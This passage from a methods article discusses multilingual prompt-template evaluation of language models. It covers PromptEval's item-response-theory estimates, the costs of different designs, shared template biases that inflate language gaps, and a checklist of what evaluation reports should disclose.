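Running 100 templates on every item costs 100 times as much as running one. Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval, which runs each template on a small share of the items and predicts the other results. It uses item response theory, a family of statistical models that educational testers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In PromptEval, templates take the place of students:

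```
P(correct answer to item j with template i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − βj)))
```

Here θi measures how well template i works for the model being tested, and βj is the difficulty of item j. A template with θ = 1 gives a 73 percent chance of a correct answer to an item with β = 0, and a 50 percent chance on a harder item with β = 1. The procedure is as follows:

1. The evaluator picks combinations of template and item so that every template gets about the same number of items, and every item about the same number of templates.
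2. The model answers these combinations, and the evaluator marks the answers.
3. Logistic regression estimates θ and β. In the more accurate versions, θ depends on features of the template's text, so similar templates help to predict each other's scores.
4. For each template, the evaluator averages the actual marks and the predicted probabilities for the remaining items.
5. The 100 estimated scores give the mean, the median and other quantiles.

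Polo and colleagues checked these estimates against complete results, including results for 15 models on MMLU exam questions with 100 templates. For a good estimate of the median, 200 answers per subject were enough, less than 1 percent of all combinations. That is fewer answers than running one template in full, since an average subject has about 250 questions. Extreme quantiles needed more answers. Polo and colleagues estimate that accurate quantiles take as many answers as two to four single-template runs.

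Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on three English benchmarks, and it has not been shown to work across languages. An evaluator could apply it to each language separately, as long as the formula fits the results in each one.

Sharing estimates between languages would save more but would be risky. Giving a template the same θ in every language would assume no template-by-language interaction, but that interaction is a main source of false language gaps in the additive model described earlier.

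Sharing item difficulties across languages is also doubtful. Dhar and colleagues used the same formula with models in place of templates. On their mathematics test, the rank correlation between an item's difficulty in two languages averaged only 0.50, and Swahili correlated weakly with most other languages, including French at 0.29. They did not vary the template, so this is only indirect evidence about PromptEval, but it suggests that difficulties estimated in English would poorly predict those in Swahili.

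PromptEval also helps most when there are many templates. When Polo and colleagues cut the number from 100 to 20, its advantage over averaging the available answers shrank. People can write and check five templates in a language, but 100 templates in each of 20 languages would mean 2,000 per task, so a machine would have to write most of them.

### What a full design costs

A study of 10 models in 20 languages, with five templates and 1,000 items, needs

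```
10 × 20 × 5 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 model calls
```

Evaluators who need only the mean can run fewer prompts by dividing the 1,000 items among the templates, 200 to each. The next table uses the earlier example, with a template standard deviation of 4 points and no pairing.

| Design | Model calls | Standard error of a language gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 template, all items | 200,000 | 6.1 |
| 5 templates, each with a fifth of the items | 200,000 | 3.4 |
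| 5 templates, all items | 1,000,000 | 3.4 or slightly less |
| 100 templates, all items | 20,000,000 | 2.3 or slightly less |

Dividing the items among five templates gives nearly the full benefit of using all five, without more model calls than one template needs. Mizrahi and colleagues used a similar method to save money on OpenAI's models, choosing a random paraphrase for each item and repeating the whole test 20 times. However, each template's score then rests on only 200 items and has a standard error of 3.5 points, which is too large for a useful estimate of the maximum, the worst case or the standard deviation. Assigning the same templates to the same items in every language keeps the comparison between languages paired.

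Writing the templates may cost more than running them. Five templates in each of 20 languages make 100 per task, and each one needs a writer and a checker.

### What averaging cannot fix

Averaging over several templates makes the result depend less on which template was chosen, but it doesn't remove a fault that all the templates share. Suppose every Swahili template follows an English construction, which lowers the model's score by 3 points. Using 500 such templates would narrow the uncertainty interval, but the estimated gap between English and Swahili would still be 3 points too large.

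For example, only the English template showed that XGLM could do XNLI in Chinese. An evaluator who averaged the model's scores from just the native-written and human-translated Chinese templates would have seen steady results near chance and concluded that it could not do the task in Chinese.

In the rating tutorial's simulated data, every combination of model and prompt shared another kind of bias, rating longer answers higher than people did. The average rating still looked reliable and agreed well with human ratings, so the usual checks missed the bias. It appeared only when the researcher compared the gap between machine and human ratings with answer length. An evaluator can look for a shared fault in templates by including some from different sources, such as English, translated and native-written ones, and comparing the average score for each source.

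Generating paraphrases by machine takes little effort and provides more templates, but their quality may differ between languages. Mizrahi and colleagues checked GPT-3.5's English paraphrases by hand and found that 90 percent were valid for one benchmark and 84 percent for another. Removing the faulty ones hardly changed the models' rankings, so the researchers suggest that manual checking may be unnecessary.

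Faulty paraphrases can distort comparisons between languages even when they don't change how models rank within each language. If 10 percent of the English paraphrases and 30 percent of the Swahili ones were faulty, and each faulty paraphrase lowered the score by 20 points, the average would fall by 2 points in English and 6 in Swahili, creating a false gap of 4 points.

The measured quality of machine-translated test items varies by language. Thellmann and colleagues scored translations of five benchmarks with an automatic measure that runs from 0 to 1. The typical score was about 0.87 to 0.88 for German, Danish and Swedish, but 0.75 for Latvian. The measure may be less reliable in some languages, and none of the texts were templates, so the scores are only a reason to check whether translated templates are equally good across languages.

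More fundamentally, the standard error treats the templates as a random sample from a population that nobody has defined. It could be everything that users might type, everything that a careful researcher might write, or everything that GPT-3.5 produces when asked for paraphrases. Each would have its own mean and standard deviation. Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose the templates. Until someone settles this, an interval describes the uncertainty only over templates like the ones in the study, and the evaluator has to report where those came from.

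### What a report has to disclose

Other researchers can check a claim about a language gap only if they can see what each model received and how the evaluator turned the replies into scores.

| What to publish | What others can check with it |
|---|---|
| Every template in every language, with system messages, chat markers and demonstrations | Whether the prompts ask for the same thing |
| Who wrote or translated each template, and who checked it | Whether one language got better templates |
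| How many templates the evaluator tried, including rejected ones, and the rule for choosing | Whether one language or model got more attempts |
| Label words, answer letters, scoring rule and marking program | Whether the rule favors a language |
| The share of unreadable replies in each language | Whether a gap comes from format |
| The judge model, its prompt and its error rates in each language | Whether the judge favors a language |
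| Exact model versions, dates, settings and number of runs | Whether a later change to the model explains a different result |
| Scores for every model, language and template | Whether the gap depends on one template or on the choice of summary |
| The standard error, and whether it covers templates, items or both | Whether the gap is larger than the noise |

The most useful addition is a file with the score for every item, template, language and model. With it, others can calculate any of the summaries, pair the items and test for an interaction without running a model again. For the full design above, the file would have a million rows, which an ordinary laptop can handle. Such files also help later research. For example, Polo and colleagues used results that Mizrahi and colleagues had already published to test PromptEval on two of their three benchmarks.
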